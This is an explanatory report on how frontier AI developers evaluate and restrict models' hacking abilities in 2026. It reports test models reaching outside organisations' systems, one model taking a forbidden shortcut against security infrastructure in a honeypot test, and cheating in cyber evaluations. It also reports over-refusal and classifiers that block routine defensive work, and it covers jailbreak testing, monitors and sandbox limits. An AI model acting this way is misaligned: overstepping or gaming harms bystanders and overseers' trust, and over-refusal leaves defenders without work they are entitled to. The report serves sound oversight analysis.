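# Governing AI hacking ability: safeguards on frontier models and their removal for testing

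## What cyber-capable AI models and their safeguards are

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. This ability is called dual-use because defenders can use it to repair their systems and attackers can use it to break in. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore put safeguards on their models, which are measures that limit what a model will do or what its output can cause. To measure a model's underlying ability, developers and outside evaluators also run it with some safeguards switched off. In 2026, models in such tests broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the exercise, which raised the question of who may remove safeguards, under what conditions and with whose approval.

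### Flaws, exploits and permission

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do what a system's owner meant to forbid. *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, applies the term to any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a written or unwritten security policy. Causes include programming mistakes, careless settings and unforeseen interactions between systems. The damage ranges from a leak of private data to bodily injury.

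An exploit is code or a procedure that turns a flaw into unauthorised access or control. The course definitions in Brooklyn College's *Information Security* describe a vulnerability as something that already exists in the system and an exploit as a tool that misuses it. A flaw can therefore sit in a program for years and do no harm until someone works out how to use it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so even owners who install every update immediately have no fix for it.

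Many organisations authorise specialists to attack their systems. British government guidance, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, distinguishes a vulnerability assessment, which looks for potential weaknesses, from a penetration test, in which testers attack the system to learn how easily an intruder could exploit them. The glossary entry *penetration testing* from NIST, the American standards agency, adds that testers typically work under specific constraints. The most important constraint is the scope, which defines the targets testers may attack and the actions they may take. For example, a government team must get a supplier's explicit consent before including the supplier's software in a test.

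Suppose a clinic's web server, the program that sends its booking site to patients' browsers, has a bug that makes it release medical records in response to one unusual kind of request. An engineer who wants to protect the clinic first works out what software the server runs. She reads the code or sends odd requests, watches for a response that should never occur, and then reproduces the fault to confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is. A thief takes the same steps in much the same order. Their actions differ only afterwards, when the engineer writes a fix or reports the flaw to the software's maker and the thief copies the records.

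The early steps alone give little indication of whether someone is testing a system or attacking it. The British guidance suggests that a service mark its testers' network addresses as trustworthy, because its own staff might otherwise mistake the test for a real attack. Requests to an AI model can be similarly ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who intends to patch the program or to break into it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, made the same point in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), noting that identifying a weakness helps whoever gets to it first. Legitimate and malicious requests differ in the requester's identity, permission and purpose, which the wording of a request seldom proves.

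### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers place it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on a computer and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next command. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which reports how the company tested and restricted a coding model, describes hacking tests that work this way. The model gets a Linux computer with common attack tools already installed, and a harness through which it can call those tools or type commands roughly as a person would.

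In the test runs that Anthropic examined for an alignment assessment of its 2026 incidents, the models alternated between written reasoning and tool calls for about 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, with no human turn in between. A system that works this way could complete a task that needs hundreds of small steps and involves many dead ends, even if no single answer from the model would have solved it.

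An agent can act on other computers by sending commands over a network, and a server receives the same kind of data from an agent as from a person's browser. What the agent can reach depends on the connections, passwords and permissions it has or can obtain. It can do little more than change files on its own machine if the network is closed, but open internet access also lets it register accounts, upload software and write to strangers.

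### The kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards change the model itself, and others sit in the software and the access rules around it. The main kinds are these:

- Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as a request for help with stealing passwords.
- A classifier is a separate detector that checks requests, outputs or a model's internal activity and can block them.
- Account enforcement adds up a user's suspicious activity over time and can lead to review by an expert or to a ban.
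- Trusted access gives wider permissions to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.
- Alignment training aims to produce a model that respects its instructions and stays within its authorised scope, even when a forbidden shortcut would finish the task.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring is automated review of a model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour.
- A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems.

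Developers layer these measures because each one sometimes fails. The Frontier Model Forum described layering as its members' general practice and noted that many of the techniques still need research to show that they work.

### Malicious users and unauthorised models

A criminal may persuade a model to break into a company's systems, or the model may do so unasked while working on a legitimate task. Misuse safeguards protect against people who use the model to do harm, while misalignment safeguards protect against harmful actions by the model that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement about the safety of its most capable hacking model to date, said the company had to cover both.

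A developer therefore needs different arguments for each threat before it can call a model safe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, has a separate appendix for each. If the threat is malicious users, OpenAI can try to show that they cannot get the model to use the harmful ability, that monitoring will stop them before they do serious damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. These arguments don't help much if the danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI then has to argue that the model's values or its obedience to instructions rule out the harmful action, that human and automated oversight would catch it in time, or that the model lacks the connections and permissions to carry it out.

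The threats also arise in different places. A criminal customer can't use a model until the developer releases it, but the developer's own staff run it on the developer's machines before then. Accordingly, for models it rates High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires misuse safeguards for external deployment and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

"Misalignment" here covers much less dramatic behaviour than a machine pursuing secret plans. In its assessment, Anthropic attributed its incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise they were given. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), had described the events as closer to operational failure than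 to misalignment, because the models had wrongly been told that they had no internet access. The revision shows that even a developer with the full records can find it hard to tell an honest mistake from a misaligned action.

A test that OpenAI built after its own incident isolates the behaviour more cleanly. The company gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and placed a forbidden shortcut within reach, namely an attack on the surrounding security infrastructure. This is a honeypot test. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried the shortcut in 56% of the tests, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. The instructions called for exploits, but not for exploits against those targets. A developer who had checked the user's identity and purpose with perfect accuracy would have learned nothing about whether Sol would do this. (Astra's clean record is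 encouraging, though it comes from a simulation and covers one kind of temptation.)

The distinction is between threats, and a single safeguard may protect against both. OpenAI's framework lists refusals and usage monitoring as protection against malicious users, but acknowledges that they also limit what a misaligned model can do. Anthropic later reviewed its three main incidents, none of which involved a malicious user, and found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all of them. An evaluator with honest intentions may reasonably see no need for a filter against malicious users, but removing it for testing also removes a layer of protection against the model's own conduct.

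### How evaluators measure hacking ability

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, while a safeguard test measures what it will do for a user who wants something harmful. Safeguards can hide capability, because a model that refuses a hacking task scores zero on it even if it could have solved it. For this reason, some evaluations described in OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) deliberately used lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test before applying any safety measures, again once safeguards are in place, and again as close to release as possible.

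Capture-the-flag exercises are the oldest of the three common types and come from human hacking competitions. The player must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, usually by breaking into another machine. Success is easy to score because the player either has the flag or does not. But the exercises are artificial. A solution always exists, the model is told what to look for, designers often script the path in advance, and the model's training data may include published solutions.

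An exploit benchmark measures how many flaws from a fixed set, often real ones, a model can find or turn into working exploits. CVE-Bench, for example, is a public set of 40 challenges based on real flaws in web applications. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of them, giving it only a general description of the task and no access to the applications' source code. The model succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor. A benchmark becomes less useful once models reach the top score or may have trained on its material. By September, Astra had scored 100% on another benchmark, ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the material might have been in the model's training data, so it replaced the benchmark with a set of 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that evaluation, Astra also found and used two zero-days.

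A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks, in which the model has to plan a whole operation and carry out many linked steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has used one with 32 steps, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges in that round of tests. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's own range. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the figure does not measure how reliably the model succeeded. Ranges are more realistic than single exercises, but OpenAI's had no defenders to notice an intruder and less of the clutter of a real network.

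Different tests of the same model can give conflicting results. GPT-5.3-Codex cleared the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's evaluations, yet it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a test run by Irregular, an outside security laboratory. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the High level and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. That seems sensible, because every one of these tests leaves out something that a real attack would involve.

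A sandbox is meant to provide a safe place for all of this practice. For everyday coding, OpenAI's agents run in one that by default has no network access and allows changes only to files in the current project. In a hacking test, the sandbox must also keep a model that is trying to break into things away from everything outside the exercise. It blocks only the routes its builders chose to block. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute used virtual machines, which are simulated computers, to separate its agents from the rest of its own systems, but deliberately left the internet open. The agents took action against real people and organisations without ever breaking out of the sandbox. Sandbox software also has flaws, which a model good at finding flaws may discover. OpenAI's framework warned in 2025 that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's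 ability to track every other risk.

### The year 2026 in outline

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and began a pilot of trusted access for security professionals. Other restricted access programmes followed in the spring. Between January and July, models under test reached real systems several times. The earliest known case involved an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in January. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic and AISI then found incidents of their own. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. It released the model two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) described as stronger protection against both misuse and misalignment.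 On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had received access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. In mid-November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which set out agreements with four outside organisations, including METR.

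## How developers judge when hacking ability needs restriction

Large AI developers publish frameworks for managing the most severe risks from their models. Most of these frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. To apply a threshold, a developer has to work out how a model's hacking ability could cause severe harm, define the level of ability that would make this likely, and test whether the model has reached it. People then have to interpret the results, choose safeguards and approve the release. OpenAI went through this process in August and September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its highest level for cybersecurity.

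### Threat models and thresholds

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and what currently stands in their way. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically start from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and trace the steps an attacker would have to complete. They then look for the steps at which most attackers fail today. A model that writes reliable exploits, rather than only explaining what an exploit is, removes a real obstacle if few criminals can write their own.

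OpenAI limits its framework to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives three scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the international financial system. For each, staff assessed whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. They also considered attacks the model might start on its own.

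Developers could base a threshold on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but an unreliable guide to danger. Estimating the risk itself would be the most direct approach, but it depends on guesses about the future. Most developers therefore compromise by basing thresholds on a model's capabilities, although Meta bases its thresholds on specific harmful events that a model might bring about.

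OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so in either of two ways: by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations. (A hardened target is one whose owner has added protections and closed the easy ways in.) A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

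- With tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems in real use, and turn them into working exploits.
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from nothing more than a high-level goal.

OpenAI reserves the High level for models that would significantly worsen existing threats and the Critical level for models that could create an unprecedented kind of threat. A High model needs safeguards only by the time of release or large-scale internal use, but a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. Such a model could do severe damage without being released if someone stole it, an employee abused it or it attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. When OpenAI wrote this version of the framework in April 2025, it had not yet decided what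 safeguards a Critical model should have, and it committed to halting further development until it had.

Other companies draw the line elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum collected the thresholds that its members had in force in January 2026:

| Company | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits, writing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. |
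| Google DeepMind | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
| Amazon | The model gives a moderately skilled person material help, beyond what public tools offer, in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation. |
| Meta | The model can automatically break into a well-protected corporate network, or exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. A further threshold covers large-scale fraud. |
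| Microsoft (highest of four levels) | The model gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in exploiting major flaws, or enables well-resourced experts to carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets. |

Developers revise these texts often, so some wording may have changed since the January versions. In those versions, Anthropic and Google DeepMind left more to interpretation than OpenAI did. Google DeepMind named no particular hacking skill, so its staff had to estimate how much extra harm a model would cause. Anthropic gave examples, but its staff still had to decide when an improvement was significant. A model that helps a skilled attacker write complex malware, but cannot run an attack alone, might have crossed Anthropic's threshold without coming near OpenAI's Critical level.

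Despite these differences, the Forum found broad agreement on two dangers: models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out complete attacks with no human help. Nearly every member also treats the ability to discover zero-days as a major step up. But the members have not agreed on how much help counts as significant, or on what counts as good security in a target. Most frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and leave out the expert, well-resourced groups that could do the most damage, although OpenAI did consider such groups when it assessed Astra. It is also unclear how to compare a little help for thousands of novices with a great deal of help for one attacker.

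### Tests, judgement and sign-off

OpenAI designs its tests to find the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model. Its staff use the highest settings, the best harness available and a version of the model that almost never refuses the test tasks. They begin with automated evaluations, each with a preset score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. They can follow up with what OpenAI calls deep dives, such as attacks by its own experts or tests by an outside evaluator.

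OpenAI staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so no single score decides the outcome. It then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for more testing. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the safeguards against each route to severe harm, gives evidence that they work and estimates the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose tighter conditions.

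The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The leadership can also decide without the group's participation. It appoints the group's members and chair, so the people who recommend restrictions are chosen by the executives who would answer for a delay. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision, but the framework does not require either to approve a release beforehand.

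This procedure relies heavily on judgement, as do those of other developers. The Frontier Model Forum recommended that companies base their decisions on several tests and sources of evidence, but acknowledged that it was still unclear which combination would be enough.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

In early August 2026, internal tests of OpenAI's Astra, then in development, showed large gains in coding and hacking. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the immediate measures, including stricter isolation, monitoring of all Astra agents and a pause in internal work that did not meet the new rules. A developer that acts on this weaker finding does not wait for proof that a model has reached the threshold, but restricts it until the evidence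 shows that it falls short. OpenAI had taken the same approach to GPT-5.3-Codex and the High level in February.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI summarised the finding in wording close to the zero-day exploit condition, and did not state separately whether Astra also met the condition about novel attack strategies.

Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the flawed program, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and must build an exploit. It earns credit for 16 stages on the way to full control, with results combined across five attempts. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

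The perfect score is less informative than it looks because Astra may have seen some of these flaws in its training data, a problem known as contamination. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different historical flaw and used that instead. OpenAI's replacement set contains 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this set, Astra again gained full control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two zero-days that cannot have come from published solutions. OpenAI's text gives no exact score for the set. *GPT-6 Astra*, published on the website noze, puts it at 39%, but that figure may not be comparable with the original 100% because OpenAI described the new results as rates of full control, whereas the original score pools five attempts and rewards partial progress.

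ExploitGym, a larger benchmark with 869 challenges, gives no credit for partial progress and checks that a model used the intended flaw. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported a score of 42.4%. The same model had a perfect score on another exploit benchmark, so neither score could have settled the classification alone.

OpenAI also tested Astra on 22 targets that resembled software in the company's internal systems, including components that run code or control network traffic. Astra broke 10 of them, and Sol broke one. OpenAI noted that its security does not depend on these components because it has further barriers behind them. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't assume the first barrier around such a model will hold, which is one reason a Critical model needs safeguards during development.

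The assessments by OpenAI's own experts most closely matched the wording of the threshold. The experts had Astra attack widely used, hardened software, including a browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It also developed a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours, giving an ordinary user full control of the machine.

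The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on challenges the laboratory had predicted would be easy, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The lower rate on medium challenges than on hard ones suggests that evaluators can't yet predict very well what a model will find difficult. Neither model solved any challenge in the Elite category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

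That last finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results, but the two organisations may define "hardened" differently or may have given the model different amounts of time and help. In Irregular's browser challenge, for example, the test setup lacked one of the browser's main protections, so Astra's exploit would not have given an attacker full control under ordinary conditions. OpenAI's threshold also requires success against "many" systems, while the company described success against only two in its expert assessments. OpenAI could have used these gaps to argue that Astra was only High, but it chose the stricter level. That seems right for a model that had broken into the official release of a hardened browser without expert guidance.

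OpenAI withheld the names of the products, their configurations and the workings of the exploits because some systems may still lack patches. That is a good reason, but it doesn't explain every omission. OpenAI did not state how many targets its experts tried, so readers can't compare Astra's successes with its failures. The system card's text gives numerical pass marks for several biology tests but none for the cyber tests. OpenAI published only a summary of its Safeguards Report, saying the full version could help attackers. That report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI did not mention the board's committee when it described the sign-off.

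### An outside measure of progress

AISI runs tests that do not depend on any developer's threshold. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports results on AISI's two cyber ranges, which simulate small company networks where the model starts with a foothold inside. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. It finished the 32-step range, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

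An earlier version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested had not finished "Cooling Tower". A developer that tests a model once and then keeps training it could therefore miss when it crosses a threshold. But results on the ranges are weak evidence of how a model would perform against hardened targets. AISI noted that the ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts.

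The institute also estimates how long a hacking task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, although AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting change. OpenAI promises to review its framework at least once a year, but at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of feasible tasks would grow almost sixfold in a year.

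### Weak points in the method

A model that fails to complete an attack in testing might still succeed with a different harness, more attempts or a larger budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, on its ranges and still expected better results from a larger allowance. OpenAI therefore treats every measurement of this kind as a lower bound on what a model can do, and uses the "cannot rule out" standard to account for the uncertainty. Under this standard, a developer will restrict some models unnecessarily, including for people who want to repair their own software.

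Tests also become less useful as models improve. In February, OpenAI used CVE-Bench and its own capture-the-flag exercises to assess GPT-5.3-Codex. By September it had retired both because they were saturated, meaning that scores were too high to show further improvement. Its replacements may soon saturate too. One new benchmark, SRE-Bench, tests whether models can work out how programs function without seeing their source code, and uses privately written programs to avoid contamination. Given four attempts at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% of them, compared with 68.7% for Sol. AISI has the same problem with its shorter tasks. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens, partly because success rates without the limit are too high for it to calculate a trend.

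A saturated test can still show that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far the model exceeds it. Developers respond by building tests from newer flaws and by relying more on experts. Both help, but expert assessments take days of supervised work on a few targets, and their results are difficult to compare between models.

Scores can also be too high because of contamination or cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Grading can also be wrong. OpenAI found that the public grading software for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited, so OpenAI added an AI agent to audit the results. Evaluators therefore need to read how a model reached its answer before they trust a high score, just as they need to check whether a model that failed had enough time and tools.

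A different objection is that each company writes its own threshold and decides whether its own product has crossed it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, judged the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but still underspecified. It concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how confident it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's answer is the set of checks it has built around the decision, including the board committee, a channel for employees to report violations, public disclosure of results, and outside testing where it considers this warranted and feasible. Astra's classification partly supports this answer, since OpenAI put its own flagship model at the highest level and delayed parts of its development and release. However, OpenAI released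 the model two days after the designation, and the framework gives outsiders no vote on either decision.

OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This provision could matter soon, because AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well at hacking as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. If the same gap applied to Astra, a downloadable model of similar ability would appear by spring 2027.

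The rules for Critical models themselves remain unfinished. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, with Astra's status still uncertain, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged the need for an approach that went beyond the existing framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. (The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, is a separate document on compliance with laws in California and the European Union.)

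It is therefore hard to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. It paused some training and continued other work under stricter controls, which it described publicly. These descriptions could be read as the missing specification or as a list of measures for one model. OpenAI maintains that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the same standard it applies to High models. Without a published standard for Critical models, outsiders have no fixed requirements to check that judgement against. The framework also has no level above Critical, so crossing a threshold can no longer signal that Astra's successors need stronger safeguards than Astra did.

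## How safeguards restrict ordinary users

Most people use models such as Astra or Claude Fable 5 through ordinary accounts, where the developer hasn't checked who they are or why they want help with security work. OpenAI and Anthropic let these users use the models for much everyday defensive work, such as reviewing code and patching known flaws, but try to block most help with building exploits.

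### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an engineer who maintains a clinic's booking site gives Astra the server's code and asks it to find the flaw that leaks medical records and write a program that exploits it. She wants proof that the flaw is real before she takes the site offline, but a thief could send the same request.

The model's refusal training is one layer. Astra can consider the whole conversation and decline all or part of the task. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has also trained its models on simulated agent tasks, some based on real users' sessions, to teach them to avoid harmful actions during a task as well as harmful answers. But the model cannot verify that the engineer works for the clinic. It may also comply with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get help that the model was trained to refuse.

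OpenAI also runs two classifiers on the conversation. The first, a fast model, checks only whether the content concerns a sensitive field such as cybersecurity. The engineer's request does, so the second, a slower reasoning model, compares Astra's response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. For users without trusted access, the blocked categories include large-scale automated searches for flaws and exploits that chain several flaws together. Like Astra, the classifiers can't verify who the engineer is, and they may miss an attack split into steps that each look harmless.

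Another kind of classifier examines Astra's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. If their pattern suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. This could catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. It doesn't help tell the engineer from the thief, because a working exploit is equally dangerous whoever asked for it. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model and uses them only for higher-risk cases.

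OpenAI also uses chain-of-thought monitoring to catch misaligned actions, such as deleting files that nobody asked Astra to delete. The monitor can pause or end a task while it runs, but some harm may occur first, and coverage varies between OpenAI's products. Monitoring for misaligned actions also offers little protection against the thief, because the harm comes from the thief's own instructions.

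Account enforcement can catch what a check on a single conversation misses. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review and sometimes have a person review it too. The company can then add monitoring, invite the user to apply for trusted access, withdraw the most advanced capabilities or ban the account. For accounts it considers higher-risk, it can also switch Astra to a stricter setting, in which the model refuses most of the dual-use help it would normally give. But a ban does not remove an exploit the model has already given the user. Enforcement is also harder when a business builds Astra into its own product, because many people then share one account. OpenAI lets such businesses label each end user's traffic so it can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

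Anthropic uses similar layers. In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories into which Fable 5's classifiers sort requests:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
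| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocks a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the safeguards stop more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

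The engineer's request for an exploit falls into the high-risk category. If she asked Fable 5 only to find the flaw, the intended treatment would depend on whether other widely available models could find it too. Automating that judgement is difficult because it is hard to know how well hidden a flaw is before someone finds it.

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models and passes most of the blocked ones to a less capable Opus model to answer. As a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's cyber tests, while Mythos 5, tested without those safeguards, scored far higher on skills such as exploit development. Ordinary customers therefore get the newer model for most work, but with roughly the older model's hacking ability.

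### What a refusal rate measures

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluation, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals (88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol) do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The test conditions matter more than the exact scores. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and tested the models alone, without the classifiers and account checks that protect the public product. Sol's score is low partly because the prompts targeted its generation of models. Astra had an advantage because it had been trained against similar attacks. OpenAI limited this advantage by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that had produced none of the training data.

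The result is a share of prompts, and an attacker whose first prompt fails can write another. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from refusals and developers may restrict an account that keeps trying. OpenAI ran a second evaluation closer to this situation, in which automated attackers adjusted their approach over several turns and the model had to withstand every attempt. Astra improved on its predecessors there too.

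Other differences between the test and real use make the rate too pessimistic. In the public product, a prompt that gets past the model still has to get past the other layers, and one harmful answer is rarely enough for a whole attack. But the rate leaves out the thief who sticks to permitted requests, such as asking for a review of code he pretends is his own. If he gives up on Astra and uses a different model, the clinic is no safer, even though OpenAI's safeguards have worked.

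A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses too readily. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, refused 87.5% of the same kind of cyber prompts, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI cautioned that some of Luna's high scores might reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when a request is legitimate.

Attacks on the complete system give better evidence about determined attackers. OpenAI's staff tested Astra together with its safeguards, and one part of their automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer led to successful exploits on ExploitBench. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and OpenAI added countermeasures. OpenAI's testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could read Astra's private reasoning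 and the internal safeguard policies. Four outside firms, which could see at which stage the system blocked them, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

The industry has no agreed definition of a "serious" jailbreak. Anthropic has proposed a scale that grades jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could discover them. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest level, though that does not rule out less severe ones.

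### The cost to defenders

Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. They could also interrupt long-running agents and tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task run through the company's programming interface stops. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their systems.

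OpenAI's own measurements suggest that the safeguards greatly restrict certain kinds of work. Under the default safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit, the kind of program the clinic's engineer wanted, and 7.4% of tasks that simulated an attack for defensive purposes. With the wider permissions that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, it completed 92% and 76.9% respectively. Astra can therefore usually do what the engineer asks, and her problem is almost entirely a lack of permission.

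Safeguards had been restricting ordinary users more even before Astra. When it released GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said that the model's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Because that activity was only potentially harmful, some of the blocked requests must have come from people like the engineer. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards got in the way of harmless users, and it added a button that let them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

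Practitioners complained that Anthropic's classifiers caught routine work. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his ordinary incident-response, detection and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. He was describing his first tests, which don't establish an error rate. But Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so either the safety margin included much everyday defensive work or the classifiers were triggered by security topics in general.

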